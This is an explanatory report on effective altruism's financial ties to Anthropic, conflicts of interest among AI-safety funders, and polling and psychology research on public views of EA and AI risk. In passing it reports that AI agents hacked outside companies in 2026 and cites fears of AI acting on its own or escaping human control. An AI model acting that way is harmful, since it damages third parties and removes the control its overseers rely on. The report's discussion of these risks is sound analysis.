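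Gifts on this scale could double AI safety funding even if about two-thirds of the money went elsewhere. If the founders gave away a twentieth of the pledged amount each year, they would distribute $5.6 billion, about three times what all the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026.

The money will not arrive right away. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If the share price halves before then, the value of what they can give will halve too. Nonprofits have reason to be careful, because some lost grants they had been promised when FTX collapsed in 2022.

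History is another reason for doubt. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of peril and promise around AI to make these donors feel more urgency. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, said it is hard to put so much money to use. Dario Amodei has at least publicly committed to giving. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* quotes his January 2026 essay, in which he called it "cynical and nihilistic" to dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless.

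It is just as uncertain which causes will get the money. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects much of the new wealth from AI companies to go to causes the movement supports. Torres expects the same and finds it alarming. But if the founders' denials are sincere, they may not give as effective altruists would. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes for a major effort against extreme poverty. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder will donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

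Within AI safety, the new donors may favour technical research over political campaigns. People who chose to work at Anthropic are unlikely to believe the company should stop building advanced AI, so few will want to fund activists who demand that it stop.

### Funders with shares in AI companies

Someone has a conflict of interest when they have to judge a question fairly but stand to gain from one of the answers, even if they do judge it fairly. Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company and is considering a $5 million grant to campaigners for a law that would reduce the company's value by 1%. If the campaign succeeds, the foundation loses $10 million on its shares, twice the cost of the grant. Its staff may never think about the shares, but an applicant they turn down can't know that.

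Early investors in Anthropic fund much of AI safety. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Macroscopic took part in the company's first funding round. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic depend on these investors' money, and together they account for 63% of the giving that Manifund expects in 2026. These facts don't show how many Anthropic shares each investor still owns.

A commenter on the forum post says such holdings could lead effective altruists to go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI too harshly or propose rules that suit Anthropic. Grantees might also hold back for fear of offending a funder who would not have minded. Policymakers who learn of the shares could reasonably discount sound advice. He suggests a firewall between funders with a stake in Anthropic and the people who choose grants.

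A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. The couple did not name the nonprofit. The nonprofit's charitable budget still grows when Anthropic does well, so anyone who helps decide how to spend it has some interest in the company's success.

Coefficient Giving has a stricter policy. By default, it donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that the funder expects to put hundreds of millions of dollars into such companies by the end of 2027. Coefficient Giving still has a small financial interest in the companies' success, because it also pays for bednets directly and may have to give less if the shares do well.

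The Astralis Foundation avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. It gives up much more potential funding now that Anthropic's employees are among the field's most promising new donors.

The conflict is more personal for employees of AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably quit or see his shares lose value, but he acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asked why he was taking equity at all, arguing that someone whose job is to evaluate Claude's character should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that the model is unsafe.

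### The charge that effective altruists sped up the race

Some critics, including people within the movement, believe that effective altruists helped start the race they were afraid of. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Faster AI progress leaves less time to make AI safe.
2. Effective altruists gave OpenAI and Anthropic money, staff and a reputation for caring about safety.
3. The two companies, and the competition between them, made AI progress faster.
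4. Others would not have provided the same help as soon.
5. The safety work done at these companies does not make up for the lost time.
6. So effective altruists have made a catastrophe more likely.

Most people who fear advanced AI, including Karnofsky, accept the first premise, at least if everything else stays the same. But other things do change, because researchers learn things from capable models that they could not learn from weak ones. The third premise is also plausible, since Anthropic sells some of the most capable models in the world and a strong competitor gives every other company a reason to hurry.

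The fourth premise is much weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI's original backers had promised up to $1 billion, so the grant was about 3% of the money it could in theory draw on. The commenter who reread the messages from that period thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would almost certainly still have got started, and would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. If so, the grant may have slightly delayed OpenAI's turn to business.

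Another commenter objects that AI research is partly luck. He compares it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance each time of a breakthrough that attracts large investors. A laboratory with no other money has a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough in 30 draws. A laboratory that can already afford 300 draws has a 95% chance, and 30 more raise it only to 96%. The grant therefore mattered a great deal only if OpenAI's other donors were unlikely to keep their promises.

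Anthropic might have found other backers, since its team had worked on GPT-3 and Schmidt was willing to invest. But EA-linked investors led both early rounds, and it is far from clear that anyone else would have invested as much as quickly. It is harder to say what the founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have kept making its models more capable, and there would have been one strong developer instead of two.

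Defenders mostly dispute the fifth premise. They argue that if somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it is better for people who worry about the danger to be among the builders. Such builders can study the most advanced models before anyone else and show that safety and commercial success are compatible. Governments may also take a warning more seriously when it comes from a company that would lose money by heeding it. Anthropic has published a great deal of research on alignment and on how models work internally. In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined calls to slow AI development.

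Calls for a slowdown have not yet produced one, and commercial pressure affects cautious companies too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Dario Amodei admits Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. That decision weakens the case for safety-minded developers more than general worries about motives do, because such a developer is supposed to stop when others won't. Anthropic could answer that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, but almost any company could use that argument to justify continuing.

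The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some of them want AI development to go faster, so although distrust of Anthropic is wide, the signatories don't agree on what it should do instead.

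The two complaints in Williams's essay, which AI Frontiers published on the first day of trading, need different remedies. A donor who is too close to the AI companies can give away shares, but someone who would welcome a future run by AI systems has little reason to stop AI development, even without a financial stake.

Effective altruists do not all support the AI companies. The Anthropic employee who called his firm "EA-flavored" also said that much of the strongest opposition to it comes from people associated with EA. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, now wants restrictions on AI. He has promised at least $5 million for a prize to get leading AI companies to inspect one another's security under independent supervision.

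## What the public knows and thinks of effective altruism

Very few Americans know what effective altruism is. The most detailed evidence comes from Pulse, a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement. The organisation surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 and adjusted the results to match the adult population. About 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only about 1% could clearly show that they had.

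### Measuring awareness of an obscure term

People often say they have heard of things they have never come across. Most do so because the phrase sounds familiar, they aren't sure, and they would rather not look ignorant. "Effective altruism" can sound familiar in this way because both words are ordinary.

To see how often people claimed to have heard of terms they hadn't, Rethink Priorities put an invented term, "Globally neutral advocacy", on the same list, and 8% said they had heard of it.

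| Name or term | Claimed to have heard of it |
|---|---|
| Doctors Without Borders | 63% |
| OpenAI | 62% |
| Gates Foundation | 59% |
| Effective giving | 21% |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | 20% |
| FTX | 16% |
| Effective altruism | 12% |
| Globally neutral advocacy (invented) | 8% |
| GiveWell | 6% |
| Longtermism | 5% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4% |
| William MacAskill | 1–2% |

More people recognised the invented term than longtermism or GiveWell, and about as many recognised MacAskill as recognised a made-up person. Most of the 21% who recognised "effective giving" probably took it to mean giving that is effective. OpenAI scores highly because of ChatGPT, and people can know the company without knowing anything about effective altruism.

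Rethink Priorities therefore asked people who picked effective altruism from the list how well they understood it. Anyone who claimed at least a basic understanding had to explain it briefly. To pass the strict test, the explanation had to refer clearly to one of the movement's core ideas, such as doing the most good through charity or careers, or to people or scandals associated with it. A vaguer explanation that hinted at those ideas passed only the loose test, and a definition copied from the internet did not count. About 1% of adults passed the strict test, and 1–2% passed at least the loose one.

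These tests can still count people who don't know the movement. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a 2022 survey of 6,130 people in which many respondents worked out a good definition from the two words alone, and some said they had done so. Others seem to have looked it up. About 10% of those who passed the strict test also claimed to know "gastronomic realism", an obscure philosophical term that fewer than 3% of the whole sample recognised. The tests also miss people who once heard of effective altruism and forgot what it was, but Rethink Priorities thought its 2022 estimates were more likely to be too high than too low.

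The 2022 estimates were 6.7% on the loose test and 2.6% on the strict one, well above the results for 2025. This does not necessarily mean that awareness fell, because in 2022 the researchers also graded explanations from people who had heard the term but said they didn't really know what it meant, whereas Pulse required at least a basic understanding.

Heavy press coverage of FTX's collapse evidently taught many Americans who Bankman-Fried was, but it does not seem to have made effective altruism, the movement he supported, much better known. The Nonlinear Library, which turns EA Forum posts into audio, carried the results of an October 2023 survey, taken almost a year after the bankruptcy. About 16% of adults claimed to know effective altruism, 3% passed a basic check and about 1% passed a stricter one. The researchers saw no sign of a dramatic increase in awareness.

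In 2025 men were two to three times as likely as women to know of effective altruism. Awareness peaked between the ages of 25 and 45 and rose with income and education. Among people who had been to university, those who had attended an elite one were more likely to know of it. Democrats had been more likely than Republicans to know of it in earlier surveys, but the gap had narrowed. People who work in technology, journalism or government could easily overestimate how well known the movement is, because their colleagues are more likely than most people to have heard of it.

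### Attitudes among people who know the movement

Among people who could explain effective altruism, 65–70% had a positive view of it and 20–28% a negative one, depending on the test. But these percentages describe very few people, since 1% of 5,600 is 56. In a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error on a result of 65% is about plus or minus 12 percentage points.

The tests also affect who gets counted. People who can explain a little-known movement have often sought it out, which probably makes the group friendlier to it than average. But someone who knows effective altruism only as Bankman-Fried's philosophy can pass the strict test by mentioning him. In the 2024 wave of Pulse, nine people mentioned FTX in their explanations. All nine had a negative view of effective altruism, and they made up more than half of the people in the aware group with a negative view.

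Among people who passed the strict test in 2025, those who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism at 4.4 on the survey's scale, compared with 5.6 for those who had not. The gap was almost as large on the loose test. This is a correlation, and people who remember FTX may follow the news more closely and have read other criticism. But the nine answers from 2024 suggest that the scandal explains at least part of the gap. If so, the damage may fade, because the share of adults who claimed to have heard of FTX fell from 19% to 16% between the two waves.

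### Attitudes after a short description

Rethink Priorities showed a short description of effective altruism to survey respondents who had not heard of it. From their answers, it estimates that 57% of adults who have not heard of effective altruism would respond positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively.

The description makes effective altruism easy to like. It refers to finding the "most effective ways of doing good", and its one detailed example is comparing charities by what they achieve per dollar. AI comes at the end, as an example of a risk to the long-term future. The description omits FTX, the movement's ties to AI companies, and the fact that funding one cause leaves less money for others. A critic might describe wealthy donors who put people not yet born ahead of people who are hungry now, and that description would probably get a colder response. The 57% therefore shows how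 many people like the movement's aims as its supporters would explain them.

It is also hard to say whether 57% is high, because almost any charity might do well if people read a friendly paragraph about it first. A commenter on the results asked how effective altruism compares with the Gates Foundation or Google, and Rethink Priorities said it should be able to include such comparisons.

People who already knew of effective altruism were more likely to like it than people who had just read a few sentences about it, but they were also about three or four times as likely to dislike it. Those who already knew of it were more educated and more often male, and their opinions could reflect the movement's history. The comparison therefore does not show that people turn against effective altruism as they learn more.

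Among Democrats, 67% responded positively to the description and 4% negatively, compared with 50% and 10% among Republicans. Older people and those with less education also responded less favourably. Women, Black adults and Hispanic adults liked the ideas more than the population as a whole but were less likely to have heard of them.

Support for the ideas fell slightly between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, mainly because some people moved from positive to neutral. The drop was largest among Republicans, older people and the less educated. Positive responses fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats. Even so, in early 2025 five times as many Republicans liked the description as disliked it.

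### Opinion since the attacks of September 2026

Pulse finished its 2025 interviews about 17 months before Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism by name. More people have probably heard of the movement since. The effect of the FTX scandal on public awareness is an imperfect guide to how many, because most FTX coverage was about a cryptocurrency fraud, whereas the 2026 attacks targeted the movement itself.

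The 65–70% approval among people who know the movement is probably the most outdated figure, because a small number of newcomers could change it substantially. Suppose that 1% of adults knew of effective altruism in 2025 and 67% of them liked it. If another 4% heard of it in autumn 2026 and 40% of those liked it, approval among all who knew of it would fall to about 45%, even if nobody changed their mind. Republicans who first hear of the movement from officials they trust will probably think worse of it than those who read Rethink Priorities' description.

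More recently, the philosopher Peter Singer (2026), whose work helped inspire the movement, wrote in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that it "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets. He cites an article in *The Economist* from 1 October but gives neither a percentage nor the date of the survey, so the claim may rest on opinions from before the attacks.

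### Concern about AI

Most Americans who worry about AI do not know about effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey also asked people how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and on society. It found that 37% worried "only a little bit" and 19% not at all, which leaves about 44% who worried at least a fair amount. At most 2% of adults passed the loose test of knowing effective altruism. Even if all of that 2% worried about AI, they would make up less than 5% of the people who worried at least a fair amount.

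The movement may have influenced some of the others indirectly. When the head of an AI company goes on television to warn of disaster, viewers may be hearing an argument that effective altruists helped spread. Pulse had no question about where people's worries came from.

Worry about AI grew after 2023 and then nearly levelled off. A randomly chosen respondent from early 2025 would be more worried than one from the April 2023 survey 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Between the 2024 and 2025 waves of Pulse, the figure was 51%.

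About half the sample also rated statements about AI from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). A statement of concern about problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy averaged 1.4, one about severe dangers from AI averaged 1.2, and a call to speed up AI development averaged −0.3. People who agreed with one statement of concern tended to agree with the other, so most of the public does not seem to see the two concerns as rival causes.

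Polls from 2026 show widespread unease about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. It found that 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, 18% expected a positive one and 35% thought the good and bad would be about equal. The negative share was 42% in February and March, but the difference is within the margin of error.

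Opinion on data centres changed much faster. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. People can picture a data centre next to their homes, so this worry differs in kind from fear of what AI might one day do.

Annenberg also asked how people expected AI to affect 13 areas of life, some in the spring and some in the summer. Expectations were worst for personal privacy, where 69% foresaw a negative effect, followed by children's safety online at 61% and jobs at 58%. Medical research was the only area where more people expected benefits (57%) than harm (16%). The 13 areas did not include human extinction or loss of control over AI, so these answers are weak evidence of how the public views the dangers that most concern effective altruists.

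CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll about something much closer to those dangers. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and they want to slow development but not stop it. The poll came out after news that AI agents had hacked outside companies, so the worry may have been unusually high that month. Still, most Americans now share a fear that was once mostly confined to a small community, one that most of them had never heard of in 2025.

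Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), also from September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

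The wording of a question can make the public look much more or less friendly to AI. When the polling firm Echelon Insights asked people for their overall impression of AI in the third quarter of 2026, 53% said it was favourable and 40% unfavourable. People respond less favourably to questions about particular uses. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey on how people would feel if they learned that AI had played a part in something such as a speech, a song or a news article. Reactions to all seven scenarios were more negative than positive, though many people had no opinion either way.

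People can find AI useful and still distrust where it is heading. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of the heaviest AI users expected AI to be bad for the country, and the same share expected it to be good. About 63% of these users said the government had done too little to regulate it.

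## Why the ideas are hard to explain

Most Americans like effective altruism when they read a short description of it, but agreeing that people should do the most good is much easier than accepting that this means working on AI. The argument for AI safety involves numbers too large to picture, small probabilities, concern for strangers and a ranking of good causes. It also has many steps, which its supporters often explain in jargon.

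Much of the research on these obstacles comes from psychologists who sympathise with the movement. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, treat effective altruism as a desirable goal and ask why people fall short of it. EA grants funded the review by Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*. Some of what these researchers call bias is a moral view that a thoughtful person could defend, though their sympathies don't make the experiments wrong.

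### Insensitivity to scale

People show scope neglect when their concern fails to grow with the size of a problem. Schubert and Caviola cite a study in which Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch asked some people how much they would pay to clean up polluted lakes in one region of Ontario, and asked others about the whole province. Both groups offered similar amounts.

Donors gave $3.1 billion after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, which affected 3 million people, and $2.1 billion after that year's floods in Pakistan, which affected 20 million. That is about $1,000 per person affected in Haiti and $100 in Pakistan. Scope neglect is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the earthquake killed far more people.

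Scope neglect weakens when people see their options side by side. Most appeals for money arrive one at a time, so donors have nothing to compare them with. When researchers asked directly, a large majority of people said aid should rise in proportion to the number of victims.

Human extinction is the largest loss of life possible, but most people do not consider it uniquely bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. People who thought extinction was the worst outcome then had to decide whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second difference found extinction uniquely bad.

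The researchers asked each of 1,251 British and 855 American adults one of five versions of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who had ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British adults | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
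| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but humanity has a wonderful future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people overlook the future lost to extinction because they feel strongly for the victims. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when it resulted from sterility rather than immediate deaths, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance.

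With 8 billion people alive, the first gap is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only the living should therefore choose the first, so these answers don't show that people are bad with numbers. The disagreement is about whether people who don't exist yet count too. Half the British sample remained unpersuaded after a reminder about the long term, which suggests that many had not simply forgotten to consider the future.

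People who already work on the problem see it very differently. The researchers also recruited people through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups, and kept those who called existential risk their most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the plain version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. An effective altruist who starts from that judgement is therefore likely to lose most listeners immediately. Starting from the deaths of people now alive is safer, since 78% of a separate American sample said extinction would be bad.

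### The pull of the near and dear

Most people care more about their family, their neighbours and their own country than about strangers. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, measured this preference in 1,403 Americans, repeating experiments that other researchers published in 2011. They asked some participants to divide money between a charity for children in their own country and one for equally needy children elsewhere. On average, these participants gave 61% to 65% to the children at home, depending on where the other children lived.

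The preference is clear but not overwhelming, since more than a third of the money went abroad. The experiment also held need equal, whereas the usual argument for giving abroad is that the same money does far more good there.

Personal ties affect which causes people give to, as well as which countries. Schubert and Caviola describe a study by Jonathan Berman and colleagues in which people learned that experts rated arthritis research as the most effective, heart disease research second and cancer research last. Most still preferred to give to cancer research, probably because many had lost someone to cancer.

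Most people also thought that a donor should give according to personal feeling. But when Berman and colleagues asked about the president of a medical research centre, most said that the president should choose arthritis, the more effective option. People seem to expect effectiveness from someone whose job is to spend other people's money. An argument about what governments should do about AI may therefore meet less resistance than the same argument about where a donor should give.

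People's concern for those close to them works against appeals on behalf of strangers who need bednets or people born in a thousand years. AI safety is unusual because this concern can work in its favour, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the listener's own children. But the danger has no victims yet, so advocates cannot publish a photograph of one. In 1987 people gave more than $700,000 for "Baby Jessica", a girl trapped in a Texas well. However, several studies of the supposed preference for identifiable victims have failed to replicate, so the lack of one may matter less than this example suggests.

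### Discomfort with ranking good causes

Many people split their donations because they find it unfair to give everything to the best charity and leave out the people the second best would have helped. In one of Chan and Feldman's experiments, one charity could save a life for $10,000 and another needed $12,500 to save a similar person. Participants gave 19% of their money to the more expensive one.

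They gave even more, 31%, to a less effective charity when it spread its money over several projects. Some of this splitting seems to come from a mistake rather than a sense of fairness. When Chan and Feldman asked another group which split was right and which was most efficient, the two sets of answers were similar.

Many donors also underestimate how much charities differ in effectiveness. Caviola and colleagues report that experts think the best charities for the global poor achieve about 100 times as much per dollar as typical ones, while the public's estimate is about 1.5 times. In a related experiment, people divided $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. When researchers told them the experts' figure, the share who gave everything to the more effective charity rose from 37% to 56%, but the other 44% still split their money.

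Discomfort with ranking causes affects AI safety even when nobody proposes a ranking. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". In a survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked another 1,101 people whether they agreed and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the comments of the 342 who disagreed.

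The most common reason, given by 36% of the opponents, was that other problems matter more. Younger opponents gave this reason more often (43%) than older ones (28%). "It's not nuclear war bad", one opponent wrote. Many named climate change, which the statement doesn't mention.

The word "alongside" means only that AI belongs on the list, but many opponents evidently read the statement as a claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. Some of them might well support rules for AI if nobody made the comparison. If 31% of the sample disagreed and 36% of those put other problems first, these opponents were only about 11% of everyone who answered.

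### Small probabilities and vast stakes

Expected-value reasoning often favours an unlikely benefit over a certain one, and many people resist this. Caviola and colleagues report that many donors think a charity that saves one life for certain is more effective than one with a 10% chance of saving 100 lives, although the second saves ten lives on average.

Surveys suggest that people neglect extinction for reasons other than thinking it very unlikely. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction within about a century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants. But the median American said the chance would have to reach 30% before prevention became society's very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

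Answers also depended on how the question was asked. When the researchers asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be the highest priority. When a different group of 251 ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. They asked half of a sample of 1,000 Americans to consider a smaller disaster first, the death of everyone in a city of a million people, and to say how likely it would have to be before it became the top priority. Thinking about the city first made the stakes of extinction clearer, and the median probability at which people would make extinction the top priority fell from 20% to 9.5%. Yet when this half weighed extinction against health care,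 education and other issues, they gave it about the same priority as the other half did.

Teaching people the method did not work either. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do, and 85% of them got at least two of three practice problems right. When told to use the method on extinction, they gave it no higher priority than untrained participants did. Their median estimate of its likelihood was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

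People's priorities may be fairly fixed, as Coleman and colleagues suggest, or the researchers may have asked about the wrong probability. The smallest number in the argument for AI safety is usually the amount by which a gift would lower the risk. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, cautiously estimate that $1 billion would lower it by 1 in 100,000. In one of the surveys, 92% of Americans thought that humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly, but they could still doubt that any particular project would help.

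### Many unfamiliar steps

Malaria charities are easy to explain because most listeners already know that mosquitoes spread malaria and that nets keep them out. To see why AI safety work matters, a newcomer has to accept that machines could do most human work, that this might happen soon, that they might pursue aims nobody intended, that people might be unable to stop them, that the result could be deadly, and that work done now would help. Someone who finds each claim 80% likely, given the earlier ones, should put the chance that all six are true at about 26%. That is high enough to justify precautions, but it won't feel like a firm conclusion.

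Opponents of the 2023 statement objected to different steps of the argument. About 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, though some of them worried about other harms. Another 22% said AI was not a threat yet. One recalled writing a paper in 1984 on the dangers of AI and pointed out that we were still here 39 years later, and another said they could not get Siri to take dictation reliably.

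Smaller groups thought AI would stay under human control (9%) or could not do such harm (5%), typically because it has no feelings or consciousness. Two people said it has no body. One respondent, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, wondered why nobody could just turn the computer off.

Answering one of these objections does little to answer the others. Explaining that software can do damage without a body will not persuade someone who thinks the danger is a century away. Rethink Priorities suspected that some objections came from misunderstandings, such as the belief that AI can do only what it was programmed to do. The objection that the danger is far off was more reasonable in 2023 than it is now that AI agents have hacked outside companies, but even in 2023 it did not mean that preparation could wait.

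The comments may not show people's real reasons for disagreeing. People often find reasons for an opinion after they have formed it, and someone who gives up one objection may move on to another.

### Jargon

Many AI safety terms mean little to outsiders or mean something else to them. "Alignment" can make people think of car wheels, and an "existential threat" to a newspaper is one that might close it. "Tractability" is a rare word for the simple question of whether more work would help. Coleman and colleagues avoided the problem in one survey by explaining that extinction meant that "no human being will ever live anymore".

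Replacing a technical term with plain words can lose part of its meaning. "Existential risk" includes a permanent dictatorship, for example, which "extinction" leaves out. Specialists have good reasons to use such terms with each other, but they also use them with the public. A commenter on the forum post *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong* says that effective altruists tend to answer criticism by citing their own texts. These texts are hard for the public to follow, whereas critics often write in plain language.

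### The fidelity model

The Centre for Effective Altruism responded to these difficulties by spreading the ideas slowly and in depth. It calls the reasoning behind this the "fidelity model" and describes it in *Models of Community Building*. Under this model, ideas lose content as people pass them on. They lose less when the speaker has room for several ideas and for detail, when the listener is in a mood to reconsider, and when the speaker can correct misunderstandings. A long conversation meets all these conditions, unlike a political argument on Twitter.

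The standard example is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. The full argument depends on factors such as who would have taken the job otherwise and whether the donor has skills that would do more good elsewhere. One newspaper headline reduced it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Some people concluded that effective altruism meant making as much money as possible and giving it to charities recommended by GiveWell.

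The Centre also feared that people who first heard a crude version of the ideas would dislike it and ignore better versions later. It therefore moved away from the mass media and towards meetings, local groups and detailed research. It focused on people who were already fairly sympathetic, because it found that changing opinions was harder than raising awareness.

Critics of this policy argue that silence leaves other people to describe the movement. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, written by someone who has trained more than 500 activists in using social media, agrees that books and conversations should come first. But it argues that people will discuss effective altruism online whether or not its organisations take part, usually less accurately than the organisations would. The post compares this to meeting someone who has heard about you from a friend of a friend and already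 knows an "almost you". If that impression is bad enough, the person may never want to meet the real you.

The author calls the post an unfinished draft and relies on experience rather than a test. The argument has grown stronger in 2026 because Trump administration officials have introduced many Americans to effective altruism as a villain. A lively official social media account might not have changed that, but it would have given the movement more practice at explaining itself to strangers, and more of them would have heard its side first.

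The fidelity model suits recruitment better than politics. A movement that wants a few thousand committed researchers can find them through courses and conferences. Laws on AI affect everyone and need support from voters who will never attend a conference, so advocates have to explain the reasons for them briefly. Misunderstandings also do more harm here than in charity. A donor may still buy bednets despite having a confused idea of effective altruism, but voters who misunderstand AI risk may support a law that does nothing about it.

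### A five-sentence explanation

Suppose Maya now works on AI safety after years of volunteering for a malaria charity, and a friend asks her brother why. He might answer with the five sentences in the table below. The other columns give what makes each one hard to explain and how the friend might reply.

| Sentence | Obstacle | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Maya wants to help as many people as she can, including people she will never meet. | Near and dear | Why not start with people here? |
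| She still thinks the malaria charity is excellent, but she believes she can do more good elsewhere. | Ranking causes | Don't those children matter as much? |
| Companies are trying to build AI that does almost everything better than people, and nobody knows how to make sure it will do what we want. | Unfamiliar steps | Can't they just switch it off? |
| If it goes wrong, it could kill everyone, including the children whom the charity has saved. | Scale | Aren't there plenty of other disasters to worry about? |
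| Her own work will probably change the odds only slightly, but so much is at stake, and so few people are working on it, that she thinks it is worth doing. | Small probabilities | Why give up years for something that probably won't matter? |

The last three sentences use plain phrases instead of jargon: "do what we want" for "alignment", "kill everyone" for "existential risk", and "so few people are working on it" for "neglectedness". Each replacement has a drawback. For example, people want different things, so "what we want" hides the question of whose wishes an AI system should follow.

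The explanation also leaves out how likely the disaster is, how anyone knows that safety work helps, and the possibility that that work speeds up AI. Maya's brother can address these points if the friend asks, but people who read only the five sentences in a newspaper would miss them, as the fidelity model predicts.

In April 2026 George Rosenfeld, who helps run Coefficient Giving's work on catastrophic risks, wrote his friends and family a much longer explanation of why AI worried him. The foundation published it in May as *A personal letter on transformative AI*. He admits early on that the scenarios sound like science fiction, that most people don't take them seriously and that he was sceptical for a long time, so readers who share those doubts can keep reading without feeling foolish.

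Rosenfeld makes large numbers easier to grasp by comparing them with familiar ones. He writes that the five biggest technology companies were on track to spend over $600 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo programme. He asks readers to imagine all the change since 1500 happening in five years. He also separates three questions that people often treat as one: why powerful AI would matter, how soon it might come and what could go wrong.

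The letter avoids two of the obstacles by leaving out the reasoning that causes them. Rosenfeld thinks catastrophe is less likely than not but still "frighteningly high", so he doesn't have to defend acting on a tiny probability. He says the risks are probably greater than any other problem we face, but he doesn't compare AI safety with malaria nets, ask readers to drop another cause, or calculate how many people might live in the future. The main text never mentions effective altruism. It explains why someone might fear AI, but Maya's friend wanted to know why a person who cares about charity would choose AI over everything else.

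Even a long letter to sympathetic readers has limits. In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, Rosenfeld gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $9 billion, the figure for the end of 2025, but by the time the letter appeared, reports put it at $45 billion. When he shared the letter on the EA Forum, he warned that he was not an expert and that readers should not treat his claims as independent evidence. He says that AI takeover, which he calls the "most sci-fi risk of all", needs a deeper explanation, and he gives his family a link.

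## Which explanations of AI risk persuade people

In his letter, Rosenfeld asks readers to worry about AI without first having to accept effective altruism. Effective altruists were already arguing in 2022 about whether their own introductions should do the same.

### Dropping the philosophy

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that effective altruists often introduced AI risk by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. He thought this was an odd way to warn someone about a danger that might be only decades away. He cited Ajeya Cotra's estimate that transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that is right, AI "might kill you and everyone you know", which people can object to without a theory about future people.

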